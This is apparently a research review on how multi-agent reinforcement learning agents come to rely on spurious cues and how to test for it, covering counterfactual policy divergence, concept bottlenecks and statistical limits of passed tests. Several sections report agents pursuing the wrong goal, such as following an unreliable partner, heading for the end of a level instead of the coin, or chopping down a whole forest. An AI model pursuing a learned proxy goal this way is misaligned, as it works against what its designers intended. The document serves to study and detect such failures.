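In a team, a bias can come from how the agents behave as well as where the designer puts the goal. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) illustrates this with a self-driving car. When a traffic light turns green, the car in the next lane usually sets off, so a model might learn to accelerate in response to that car instead of the light.

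The traffic light is only an illustration. The experiments used recordings of trained agents in three cooperative tasks (several learners):

- In Two-Door, two agents have to open a red door and then a blue one.
- In Navigation, two, three or four agents have to reach their goals without colliding.
- In Giveway, two agents meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass, so one has to wait in a recess.

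Ghosh used these recordings to train world models, which predict the next state from the current state and the agents' actions. The tests score these predictions, not how well an agent acts, so they are indirect evidence about policies. An agent that planned with a faulty model might choose badly, but the experiments did not measure this.

Recordings of experts are biased because experts rarely do anything unusual. Ghosh first showed this in tic-tac-toe, where two players following the same fixed strategy drew every game. A model trained on those games would never encounter the boards that arise when a player makes a mistake. To weaken the bias, Ghosh mixed random actions into the experts' play:

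$$P^\sigma(a \mid s) = (1 - \sigma)\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s) + \sigma\,\zeta(a)$$

Here $\zeta$ chooses actions at random, and $\sigma$ sets how often it replaces the expert. The agents always follow the expert policy at $\sigma = 0$ and always move at random at $\sigma = 1$. In the traffic example, if the other car chose at random between going and waiting in 10% of cases, it would set off at 5% of red lights. This would give a model some evidence that the light and the car are different things.

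Ghosh trained models on data with $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.99 and evaluated them on three separate test sets:

| Test set | How the agents behaved |
|---|---|
| Biased-optimal | Expert play with $\sigma = 0.5$ |
| Random | Expert play with $\sigma = 0.9$ |
| Adversarial | Policies far from anything in the demonstrations |

On the adversarial set, prediction error fell in all three tasks as the training data became more random, by up to a factor of 100 in Navigation. The fall is steady according to the main results, but it may not continue at high levels of randomness. According to the paper's theoretical appendix, error stops improving or gets worse at values such as 0.75 and above.

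Teams may need more randomness than single agents, because all the agents will very rarely depart from their habits at once. If each agent acts at random independently in 10% of steps, two agents do so together in only 1% of steps, and four agents in 0.01%. In Navigation, though, errors on the adversarial set stayed around 0.001 of the natural variation in the next state when Ghosh went from two agents to four. Each agent's movement there may depend mostly on its own action, so the result may not carry over to tasks in which one action's effect depends on another agent's.

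### Was it the randomness or the causal graph?

Most of Ghosh's models also received an estimated causal graph, a map of which variables affect which others. The graphs became more accurate as $\sigma$ rose, and models with more accurate graphs made better predictions. This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that the graphs improved the predictions.

Across 1,240 trained models, however, this link disappeared when Ghosh took $\sigma$ into account. More random data had improved the graphs and the predictions separately. Given the same data, a model without a graph did as well as one with a graph. A correct graph did help when the models had incomplete information. In a stretched version of Two-Door with partial observations, the main model with a graph had about half the error of the model without one. Deliberately corrupting the graph made predictions worse in every group of environments.

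### Random actions don't replace new layouts

Ghosh also ran the trained models in seven altered environments without further training. In one, the recess in Giveway was below the corridor instead of above it. In another, the Two-Door room was mirrored left to right, so an agent that had always been on the right was now on the left.

For each model, Ghosh divided the error in the altered environment by the error in the original one. In the three layouts that rearranged space, the median ratio rose from 1.9 for models trained with $\sigma = 0.01$ to 5.3 for those trained with $\sigma = 0.99$. Ghosh attributes this to random actions, which give a model more varied experience of the original layout but none of a new one. When Ghosh kept the Two-Door room but let agents leave at one edge and reappear at the opposite one, the ratio stayed close to 1, so unfamiliar positions seem to have increased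 the error more than a changed rule of movement did.

The ratio can rise as training data becomes more random even if the models' errors in the new layouts shrink. Suppose the error fell from 0.010 to 0.002 in the original layout and from 0.019 to 0.0106 in the new one. The ratio would rise from 1.9 to 5.3. It measures how much accuracy a model loses when it moves, relative to its accuracy in the original layout, so it can't show which model is more accurate after the move.

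The closest experiment to a cue-breaking test was a version of Two-Door that reversed the relationship between an observed signal and what happened next. The models still performed well, but Ghosh attributes this to the closed red door, which confined the agent and made its movements easier to predict. So the result can't show whether the models relied on the signal. A better test would reverse the relationship without restricting the agents' movement.

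Adding random actions can also leave the data without the cooperation that a model needs to learn from. In Giveway, one agent has to wait in the recess while the other passes, and a few random moves can ruin the manoeuvre. Ghosh suggests choosing random actions for particular situations instead of adding them everywhere.

### Does variety in layouts help a team?

The Dual Destination experiments by Jha and colleagues (several learners) provide more direct evidence about policies, because they measured how well the agents played. Agents trained with randomised starts and goals coordinated well with new partners, even on a layout they had never trained on. In this training method, called "cross-environment cooperation", agents can't earn much reward by memorising who goes up and who goes down, because the correct routes change between episodes.

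Jha and colleagues also applied the idea to Overcooked, training agents on many kitchen layouts before pairing them with new partners. Changing the kitchen makes cues tied to particular squares unreliable, such as the usual place of the onions, but a habit that works in every kitchen may survive, such as always letting the same player go first. An agent could learn to depend on that habit across any number of layouts and still fail with a partner that doesn't share it. A similar problem remained in OvercookedV2 after agents practised from states that other agents had created, where partners used different signals for the same recipe.

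Neither experiment measures how strong a bias must be for agents to rely on it, because both compared fixed layouts with varied ones and did not test a cue at several strengths. A direct test could give one player the shorter route to the onions in 50%, 90%, 99% or 100% of training kitchens, then give the shorter route to the other player. If teams trained at 99% still sent the same player for the onions after the switch, researchers could replace one partner at a time to see whether each agent was responding to the layout or to the other player. They would need several teams at each strength, since Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the same bias can affect one training run but not another.

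## Can reliance be seen in the agents' actions and internal variables?

To a large extent, reliance can be seen in the agents' actions and internal variables. Researchers can change one part of what an agent observes and measure how much its action probabilities shift. If they design the agent's network for the purpose, they can also overwrite one of its internal estimates, such as the direction a teammate is facing. These methods can show which features an agent uses even when its team's score stays the same, but not whether the agent is wrong to use them.

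Reliance may not lower the team's score, because teammates can make up for it. If one of three predators runs after a misleading partner, the other two may still catch the prey. The changed cue may also make no difference in the episodes that the testers run. Suppose B follows A on the five-by-five grid, and the testers alter B's view of A. If the altered A still appears at the goal in 90 of 100 episodes, B succeeds in those, and the pair's score falls by only 10 points even though B relies completely on A.

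### Measuring the change in an agent's actions

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, introduced counterfactual policy divergence, which measures how much a policy's action probabilities change when a researcher replaces one part of its observation. Call that part $x$ and the rest of the observation $z$. The researcher leaves $z$ alone, replaces $x$ with a valid alternative $x'$, and compares the two sets of action probabilities. In a simplified version of the formula in Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, the measure is

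$$CPD = E_{x,z}\, E_{x'} \Bigl[ D_{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x', z) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, z)\bigr) \Bigr]$$

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

As an invented example, suppose B is choosing between north and east. When A is in its real place, B goes north with probability 0.9. The researchers then make A appear on three other squares.

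| Where A appears | Probability of north | Probability of east | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alternative | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second alternative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Third alternative | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.76 |

The second row comes from

$$0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

The average over the three alternatives is about 0.76. The researchers would repeat this in many situations and average the results. Swapping the two distributions in the second row would give 0.37, so researchers should compare only values calculated with the distributions in the same order.

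Nobody else moves before the comparison, so the measure captures only B's own response, and testers don't need to replay A's actions.

But a change in actions doesn't always hurt performance. If the goal lies to the north-east, north and east may be equally good first moves, and even the shift in the third row would do no harm. A small shift at one decisive step, however, could make the agents lose an episode while barely affecting the average.

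The alternatives also have to be plausible. In Pong, almost any new position for the opponent's paddle would separate it from the ball, and the two are rarely apart in ordinary play. A large divergence could then mean either that the agent uses the paddle or that the unfamiliar combination disrupts its policy. Football is more convenient because researchers can start each game with the players and the ball in random places, so most of the replacement positions could have occurred in training.

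### Two-against-two football

Liu and colleagues trained a population of 32 agents to play football in teams of two. Each player was a simple simulated body that could accelerate, turn and jump. The researchers drew four agents at random for each training match, so no agent could depend on the habits of a regular partner.

At each step, the researchers replaced one part of an agent's observation with 10 valid alternatives and measured how much the agent's policy diverged. The ball's position had a strong effect, which peaked early in training. The other players' positions had a smaller effect, which stayed level until about 5 billion training steps and then rose as the players spread out and stopped running straight at the ball. Between 5 and 20 billion steps, the teammate's position increasingly mattered more than either opponent's.

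The early pattern fits the agents' rewards, which included a bonus for moving towards the ball. Liu and colleagues interpret the later rise as evidence of cooperation, but the measure would also rise if a player responded more to its teammate because the teammate's movements indicate where the ball is going.

The researchers therefore also used a probe task, a short game from a set position where passing should clearly help. Two opponents stand in front of the player with the ball, and a teammate waits on the left or right. The researchers counted passes and interceptions in the first 100 steps of each of 100 episodes.

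| Training steps | Teammate's side | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | One side | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion | Other side | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion | One side | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | Other side | 56 | 27 |

After 5 billion steps, the player with the ball always tried to dribble, wherever its teammate was. The 31 passes in the second row may therefore have been accidental, since a pass here means only that two teammates kicked the ball one after the other. After 80 billion steps, the player looked for a pass, and its choice depended on where its teammate stood.

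The divergence results cover only agents without memory. An agent with memory carries information from earlier observations, so changing the current observation does not remove every trace of the original. Liu and colleagues therefore could not measure divergence in agents with memory, which were the most likely to have picked up cues from particular players. They suspected that these agents might overfit to the behaviour of the other agents in their population.

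### Humanoid players and agents with memory

In the 2021 study, Liu and colleagues trained several humanoid players, each with 56 joints. They first learned human-like movement, then practised skills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played two against two. Because these agents had memory, the researchers measured divergence only on the first step of a game, starting the memory in a random state. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't reveal reliance on a cue that builds up over time, such as a partner's habit of turning left.

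After about five hours of training, moving the ball changed a player's actions 40 times as much as moving its teammate, and 700 times as much as moving either opponent. After 80 billion steps, or about six weeks, these ratios had fallen to under 5 and 10. The effects of moving the teammate and opponents had grown, so a weaker response to the ball could not alone explain the drop.

The study's probe games lasted five seconds. A passer started deep in its own half with the ball nearby, and a receiver started near the halfway line on one of the two wings. Two defenders, drawn from a separate set of trained agents, started in the centre. The researchers recorded whether the passer kicked the ball towards the receiver's side.

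The receiver was equally likely to start on either wing, so a passer that always kicked to the right would succeed about half the time. Early in training, the score fell below 50%, perhaps because the players were trying to keep out of each other's way. By the end, it was 60%. The passer had learned to take some account of the receiver, but it still kicked the wrong way fairly often. The probe therefore measures whether players respond in a useful direction, which the divergence ratios can't do.

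The researchers also found that the agents' estimates of future reward tended to be higher when the ball travelled towards the receiver, but the correlation was only 0.2 to 0.4.

### Information that a network holds but may not use

Liu and colleagues also examined the humanoid players' memory. They labelled moments of play with features such as "teammate is closest to the ball", then trained a linear classifier to recover each label from the numbers in an agent's memory. They compared it with a classifier that used the raw observations.

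Some features were easier to recover from the agent's memory than from its observations, including which player was closest to the ball and whether the agent was shooting. Whether a teammate had fallen was harder to recover from the memory, which may mean that this mattered less to the agent's play. Agents whose memory allowed better predictions of future events also tended to be stronger players.

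Decoding can suggest candidates for a cue-breaking test, but it can't show that an agent acts on the decoded information. In Pong, a classifier could recover the ball's height almost perfectly from a network that stored only the height of the opponent's paddle, because the two are nearly always equal. Gross and colleagues used gaps between value estimates to select starting states, but those gaps don't identify a feature either.

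### Overwriting a named estimate

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, made internal variables easier to test by building names into the network. In a concept bottleneck policy, the agent first turns its observation $o$ into estimates $\hat{c}$ of concepts that people have chosen, such as its teammate's position and orientation. It then chooses an action $a$ from those estimates alone:

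$$o \;\rightarrow\; \hat{c} = f(o) \;\rightarrow\; a \sim \pi_{\text{act}}(\cdot \mid \hat{c})$$

Training rewards good play and penalises inaccurate estimates. If $L_{RL}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $L_C$ is the error in the estimates and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy counts, the total loss is

$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda L_C$$

After training, an experimenter can overwrite one estimate, for instance with zero, and leave the others unchanged. If the team's reward falls, the agent was using that estimate.

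Grupen tested this in a cooking game in which two learning agents put tomatoes in a pot and deliver the soup. One kitchen had ingredients and tools on both sides, so the agents could work together or separately. Some pairs divided the work, with one agent fetching tomatoes and the other carrying dishes. When Grupen overwrote everything these agents estimated about each other, their reward collapsed. The same change did not reduce the reward of another pair that had learned to cook separately.

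Grupen then took pairs of agents that worked together and overwrote their estimates about the teammate one at a time. Only overwriting the estimate of orientation made a difference. This was surprising because one might expect the agents to use other information too, such as where the teammate was and what it was carrying.

### Was the overwritten value simply unfamiliar?

The drop in reward could have come from feeding the policy an unfamiliar estimate. To check this, Grupen recorded how often each agent faced each direction during play. The agent that fetched tomatoes mostly faced south and east, so its partner's policy had mostly received estimates of "south" and "east", not "north" or "west". Grupen took the average estimate for the most common direction, made a version of it for each of the four directions, and overwrote the partner's estimate with each one.

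Reward fell whether or not the replacement direction was familiar, so unfamiliar directions can't explain the drop. It could still be due to a familiar direction appearing in an unfamiliar situation. For example, "south" may be common overall but very rare when the teammate is standing at the pot. A stricter check would take replacement directions from moments when the teammate was in the same place and carrying the same thing.

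Grupen also trained new agents without an estimate of orientation, and they instead came to depend on whether their teammate was holding soup. Grupen considers this kind of narrow dependence one reason agents often fail with new partners. Because overwriting estimates can't confirm that explanation, testing it would require pairing the agents with new partners.

The names of the estimates could also be misleading, because an agent's estimate of orientation, for example, might encode other information too. This problem is known as concept leakage. Grupen tested for it in another game by replacing all the agents' estimates with the true values. The agents' reward fell only slightly, whereas it would have fallen sharply if they had been relying heavily on the extra information.

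Across Grupen's environments, agents with bottlenecks performed as well as ordinary ones as long as $\lambda$ was no higher than 0.5. However, results about reliance apply only to the agents with bottlenecks, since an ordinary agent trained on the same task might use different features. Researchers also have to list the concepts in advance and supply their true values during training.

### When one agent's reliance affects another

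The cooking agents also show that a team's reward can hide a problem with one agent. Grupen overwrote agents' estimates about themselves, including their own positions. This sharply reduced the reward when both agents were contributing. In one pair, an agent stood still while its partner did the work, and overwriting the idle agent's estimates did not change the reward. If that agent had learned a spurious cue, the team's reward would not have revealed it.

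In Clean Up, by contrast, interfering with one agent affected another. Agents in this game harvest apples, which grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, so an agent can benefit from cleaning that others do. When Grupen overwrote the agents' estimates, the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together, which at first suggested that the two agents were coordinating.

Grupen overwrote every estimate in turn, recorded the effects on all the agents, and used a statistical method to link changes that had similar effects. No link connected Agent 1's estimates about Agent 2, or Agent 2's estimates about Agent 1. A strong link did connect two of Agent 1's other estimates, the nearest pollution and the direction Agent 4 was facing.

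According to Grupen, Agent 4 regularly left its patch to clean the river, and apples then appeared in the patch it had left. Agent 1 used its estimates of Agent 4's direction and the pollution to decide when to go and take the apples. When either estimate was wrong, Agent 1 went off course and collided with Agent 2. Agent 2's reward fell because of these collisions, not because it relied on Agent 1.

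The links alone can't establish this chain of events, because they show only that two changes had similar effects. Recordings of play also support that chain. A tester could check it further by making Agent 4 turn towards the river without cleaning it, then recording whether Agent 1 still goes to the patch.

### Searching ordinary networks for biases

Most trained agents have no bottleneck. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) argues for studying the agents' networks as they are, because networks designed to be readable can be hard to scale to complex tasks. It suggests looking for "Clever Hans" biases, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language. Feature-importance methods could help find them, and comparing what different agents respond to could make the explanations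 more specific to teams.

Poupart and colleagues propose directions for research and report no new experiments. They warn that explanations can be misleading and that researchers have no known correct explanation to check them against. The importance maps in Pong show why this is a problem. One solution is to plant a cue during training, as Gajcin and Dusparic did in their traffic world, and check whether the explanation method detects it. Poupart and colleagues also mention methods that alter a network's internal activity, which could test whether information that a classifier can recover affects the agent's actions.

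Other recent work makes policies easier to understand but does not directly test for spurious cues:

- *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks whether analysing policies alone, without rewards, can show how one agent influences another's decisions. It uses Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among the agents that contributed to it.
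- Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, generate summaries of how agents order their tasks and cooperate, and answer questions such as why an agent did not take a certain action. People who used these explanations answered questions about the policies more accurately.
- Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, train bottlenecks that learn their own concepts, so nobody has to list them in advance.

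Learned concepts could include a cue no tester had thought of, but they are unlabeled. Sun and colleagues train each agent's concepts to reconstruct its observation, which helps people link them to features of the game. A tester would still have to work out what a concept represents before deciding whether an agent should be using it.

### When is it a mistake to use a feature?

A good footballer should respond to the ball, so a large divergence for the ball is no cause for concern. To identify a spurious cue, testers also need to know whether a change in the feature should change the agent's actions. On the five-by-five grid, this is easy to work out. The goal's position should affect B's route, but A's position shouldn't, because both agents can stand on the same square. Here are some invented divergences for two versions of B:

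| What the researchers replace | Should B's route change? | B goes to the goal | B follows A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal's position | Yes | 1.30 | 0.05 |
| A's position | No | 0.04 | 1.20 |
| Lamp's position | No | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The second column comes from the rules of the task. Without it, the last two columns would show only that the agents use different information. The agent that follows A responds to information it should ignore and fails to use information it should take into account.

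In football, a teammate's position should affect a player's actions, but the right amount is hard to specify because it depends on the situation. The probe games partly solve this problem by using situations in which the researchers know roughly what a good player would do.

The cooking agents are harder to judge because a teammate's orientation may show what it is about to pick up or put down, which is useful when two agents share the work. Grupen's result therefore shows that the agents depend on orientation, but not that orientation is a spurious cue. To test whether it is, testers could pair an agent with an equally skilled partner that turns at different moments. If the agent still responded to each turn in the way that suited its old partner, even when it could observe that the new partner was doing something else, it would be using orientation as a substitute for what the partner was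 doing.

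## What does a failed or passed test establish?

A failed cue-breaking test shows that changing the cue made the agents do worse, but even a well-controlled test can leave several possible explanations for the drop. A passed test shows that the agents can manage without the cue in the situations the testers sampled, but it shows little about other cues, partners or situations.

### Explanations that survive a controlled test

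If A and B fail far more often on the five-by-five grid after the testers change a cue, but a matched shift does little harm, at least five explanations are still possible, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What might have happened | What would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | A goal in the south disrupts the policies more than the matched shift did | Make larger changes that leave the goal in the north, and check whether they do as much harm |
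| Lost information | The testers covered the north edge, which the agents used to work out where they were | Uncover the edge but leave the goal in the south |
| New skill needed | The southern goal is behind a door that the agents never learned to open | Put the same door in front of a northern goal |
| Shared convention | The testers replaced A with a stranger, and B and the stranger each wait for the other to move first | Pair B with an equally skilled partner that moves first |
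| Wrong goal | Both agents walk to the north edge, whatever is there | Put the goal on the east and west edges too, and record where the agents finish |

Unfamiliar input complicated one of the single-agent CoinRun experiments. jbkjr and Langosco used a tool that highlights the parts of the screen that raise an agent's estimate of future reward. It highlighted the coin on ordinary levels, but generally stopped doing so once the coin had moved. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on an earlier study of CoinRun agents, pointed out in a comment that the agent had trained on one version of the game and the levels with moved coins came from a slightly different one, so both the coin's position and the game version had changed. Running the tool on the second version with the coin in its usual place would separate the two effects. Hilton had no doubt about the behaviour itself, which was best described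 as heading for the end of the level.

In the maze test where an agent chose a yellow gem over a red line, the agent may sometimes have been unable to see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test with one learner at a time. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, and they found that this made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They then drew new objects that stayed visible and removed dead ends from the maze. The first agent they trained after these changes still preferred the gem, so poor visibility was not the whole explanation.

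The remedy depends on whether agents lack a skill or have the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of actions and one that predicts reward. Improving the first model should make the policy more competent, but if the reward model is biased, better planning can make the policy pursue the wrong goal more efficiently.

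A team's low reward is not enough to show that its agents failed to coordinate, as Gross and colleagues acknowledge about DisQ. They define a coordination failure as a failure caused by incompatible choices, even though each agent picks the action it values most.

In Speaker Listener, where several learners have separate networks, the listener made a visible mistake, finishing nearest to a wrong landmark, in 99.2% of failed episodes but also in 64.4% of the others. The speaker may have sent the wrong message, or the listener may have misread the right one. To find out, a tester could replay the message that the speaker usually sends for the correct landmark. If the listener then goes there, the original message was probably the problem.

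### Was it reasonable to follow the expert?

The sphere-following agent (one learner with a scripted partner) kept following the anti-expert while its penalties mounted. One objection to calling this a failure is that the agent did what it was trained to do. Every partner in training knew the correct order, so a partner that always gets it wrong changes the task.

The original study's purpose gives this objection some support. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the researchers aimed to train an agent that learns from others. When the agent repeated an incorrect route after the bot had left, they took this as evidence that it had learned the route from the bot. Faithful copying was a success in that study, but Shah and colleagues counted it as a failure because they took the goal to be visiting the spheres in the correct order.

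But the anti-expert changed only how reliable the partner was, not the rules that determine the reward. Following a spurious cue is always reasonable in the sense that it earned reward in training, so the objection explains why the agent follows its partner but doesn't show that following was the intended goal.

Shah and colleagues reply that the agent could observe its rewards, so it was "straightforward in principle" for it to realise that it was going wrong. The rules of the game support this. Five spheres form ten pairs, and five of those pairs are neighbours in the correct cycle. Moving between spheres that aren't neighbours brings a penalty in either direction, so each penalty rules out a pair. An agent that never repeated a penalised pair would receive at most five penalties, however long the episode lasted, whereas an agent that followed the anti-expert through ten spheres would receive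 nine.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly penalties could outweigh trust in the partner. Suppose 1 partner in 1,000 is an anti-expert. The agent enters a wrong sphere by accident 2% of the time with a good partner, and always enters one with an anti-expert. Each penalty then multiplies the odds that the partner is an anti-expert by $1/0.02 = 50$.

| Penalties in a row | Probability that the partner is an anti-expert |
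|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 99% |

Even an agent that strongly trusted its partner should therefore give up after two or three penalties. But if the agent treats anti-experts as impossible, its odds that the partner is one start at zero, and no number of penalties can raise them. The agent had never met an anti-expert, so its training gave it no reason to think one was possible.

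The reply also assumes that an agent will use any reward it can observe. The original study found a unit in the agent's memory that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of the reward it received. Other units may have recorded the penalties, so this doesn't show that the agent ignored them. A tester could replace the observed penalties with positive rewards, and if the agent's actions don't change, it wasn't using the penalties.

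In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, a single agent kept learning as it earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. It first learned to chop so well that it usually destroyed the whole forest. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave enough trees standing. The reward corrected its behaviour only because learning continued and the trees could grow back. In a version where they couldn't, the damage was permanent.

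The anti-expert test therefore shows that the agent's trust in its partner doesn't depend enough on whether the partner is right, but not that the agent had learned how to recover and failed to do so. To find out whether such agents can learn to recover, researchers could train new agents with anti-experts in 1% of episodes, then test them with anti-experts they didn't encounter in training.

### Which goal was the agent pursuing?

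Even if a failure clearly involves a wrong goal, the agent's behaviour may fit several wrong goals. Suppose a red partner shows an agent a route, and the agent takes the same route. The agent may have learned to follow the partner, to follow anything red, or to repeat a path it has been shown. All three would produce the same actions as long as the partner stays red and keeps to its route.

Testers can tell the rules apart by changing what happens after the demonstration. In this design, the partner first shows route 1, and each cell gives the route the rule predicts afterwards.

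| After the demonstration | "Follow the partner" | "Follow the red object" | "Repeat the shown path" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red partner stays on route 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red partner leaves | No prediction | No prediction | 1 |
| Red partner takes route 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Partner turns blue and takes route 2, while a red box takes route 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The last trial separates all three rules, but it also contains the most unfamiliar objects. As a matched shift, the testers could turn the partner blue and send the blue partner and the red box along route 1 together. They should also vary which routes are used, in case the agent finds one easier.

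Knowing what an agent can observe may rule out some explanations without a test. The sphere agent's sensor showed it the colours of spheres but not of other players, so it could not have learned to follow a partner because the partner was red. The agent switched routes when the bot did, which contradicts the rule "repeat the shown path". It also continued along the route after the bot left, which the rule "follow the partner" doesn't predict. A combined rule, "follow the partner if it is there and otherwise repeat its path", fits both observations. Other rules will fit them too, so the trials can eliminate explanations but can't prove that a remaining one is correct.

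Langosco and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule. If $\eta(R)$ is the probability of a goal $R$ before the test, and $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent with that goal takes the path $\tau$, then

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Suppose a tester thinks "follow the partner" is three times as likely as "repeat the shown path". A thousand episodes in which both rules predict the same path leave the odds at 3 to 1. Now the partner changes route, and the agent keeps to the old one. If that has a probability of 0.1 under the first rule and 0.9 under the second, the odds become

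$$3 \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{1}{3}$$

One trial that separates the rules has done more than the thousand that didn't.

Looking inside the agent may not reveal its goal either. The CoinRun agent's network had two outputs, one for choosing actions and one for estimating future reward. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, its reward estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right. Across 950 images, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The estimates therefore suggest a different goal (reaching the wall) than the actions do (moving right).

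A description such as "prefers colour to shape" can also hide the real cue. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents received each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent could learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid. When the researchers replaced the red line in the test with a green one, many agents chose the green line over the yellow gem. A tester who had run only that version might have concluded that those agents preferred shape.

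The researchers then trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly. Those that preferred the green line also tended to choose a yellow gem over a red line, which makes sense if they were looking for green light. This link accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the gem. One agent preferred a green line to a red line, and a red line to a yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

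### Two standards for attributing a goal

Langosco and colleagues' standard requires both low reward and movement that looks purposeful. In their grid world, a policy that always reached the goal had the same probability of being goal-directed as one that went to the goal's old location, so only the second policy's low reward distinguishes them.

The answer also depends on which possible goals the testers list. If the list contains only orders in which to visit the spheres, an agent that follows the anti-expert will appear to be pursuing the anti-expert's order. If the list also contains "stay close to the partner", that goal could explain the agent's behavior too.

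Shah and colleagues don't need such a list, but their standard relies on more judgement. It also requires that the agent can do the intended task, so testers have to decide how little extra training shows that an agent was already "able" to do it. They choose examples in which the agent scores close to the maximum on some non-trivial task, so testers also have to decide what counts as non-trivial. They define goals relative to a setting, so a policy may have several goals in training and a different set in the test.

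The sphere agent can meet the first standard if the list includes following a partner. It meets the second if the intended task is to remember a correct demonstration, but apparently not if the task is to find the order without reliable help. Testers could check by training it briefly with anti-experts, but if it learned faster than an untrained agent, that might be because it is already good at moving around, not because it can experiment.

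For a team, testers could keep the co-players' policies fixed, treat them as part of the environment and apply either standard to one agent at a time. Any goal they attributed to that agent would then apply only when it plays with those co-players. If B appears to pursue the north edge when paired with the original A, it might appear to pursue something else when paired with a different A.

### What can 300 successes rule out?

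Suppose a team succeeds from 300 random starts without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the starts are independent, the probability of this result is $(1 - p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The testers can therefore put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 successes.

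A test on random starts can easily miss rare failures. In Coin Collector, a grid game in which two agents gather coins together, Gross and colleagues' teams failed from at most 0.04% of random starts. They counted a result as a failure if the reward was more than two standard deviations below the team's average. A team with a failure rate of 0.04% would have no failures in 300 random starts about 89% of the time.

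The bound applies only to the distribution that the testers sampled. In Simple Spread with four agents sharing a network, 27.2% of the episodes that a genetic algorithm selected had results as bad as the worst 5% of episodes from random starts. The policies were the same, and only the choice of starts differed.

A pass also reveals nothing about a cue that stayed the same throughout the test. If the lamp stood on the west edge in all 300 episodes, the team might fail every time it stands elsewhere, and the results would look exactly the same. Suppose the lamp is elsewhere in 10% of the episodes the team meets later. The overall failure rate could then be as high as

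$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 10.9\%$$

Shah and colleagues point out that training always has many such fixed features. Testers can't vary them all, so they have to choose the ones that are most likely to change or would do the most harm.

If B plays all 300 episodes with the same A, the testers have sampled 300 starts but only one partner. If they instead draw ten partners at random from a population and B never fails with any of them, up to about 26% of that population could still cause failures, because $1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$. Adding more starts with the same ten partners would not lower that figure.

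Agents can also pass a test of each cue separately and fail when two cues change together. Suppose a lamp always stands beside the goal, and agent A always walks to the goal. Agent B follows A when it can see A and otherwise goes to the lamp. B still reaches the goal if testers only hide A or only remove the lamp, but it fails if they do both, even though it can see the goal. Ten suspected cues require 10 single tests but 45 tests of pairs, and there are 1,013 possible combinations of two or more.

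Testers should also define a pass by the number of failures, not just the average reward, because the average can rise even when failures become more common. In Coin Collector with a shared network, the average reward was 27.55 from starts selected by the genetic algorithm combined with DisQ, compared with 21.41 from random starts. But the rate of very low rewards was also higher, at 25.0% compared with 8.6%, because the selected starts led to more extreme results in both directions.

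Finally, a pass means little if a team deliberately trained to rely on the cue would pass the same 300 episodes too.

### Would another training run give the same result?

A result from many test episodes may apply only to the one trained policy that was tested. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determined the network's starting values and the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no clear preference and navigated just as well. When the line was green, some agents preferred it and others preferred the gem.

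Training runs can therefore appear to agree on one test and disagree on another. A handful of runs would probably have produced similar results with the red line, but could easily have produced opposite results with the green line.

The researchers also trained 512 agents to find a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If 1 run in 500 produces such an agent, ten runs have only a 2% chance of including one:

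$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{500}\right)^{10} \approx 0.02$$

If a failure occurs in 1 of every 500 training runs, it would take about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. However, the 1 in 500 figure comes from searching many measurements for unusual agents after training, and such a search will usually find some. The figure shows that outliers can exist, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often a particular failure occurs.

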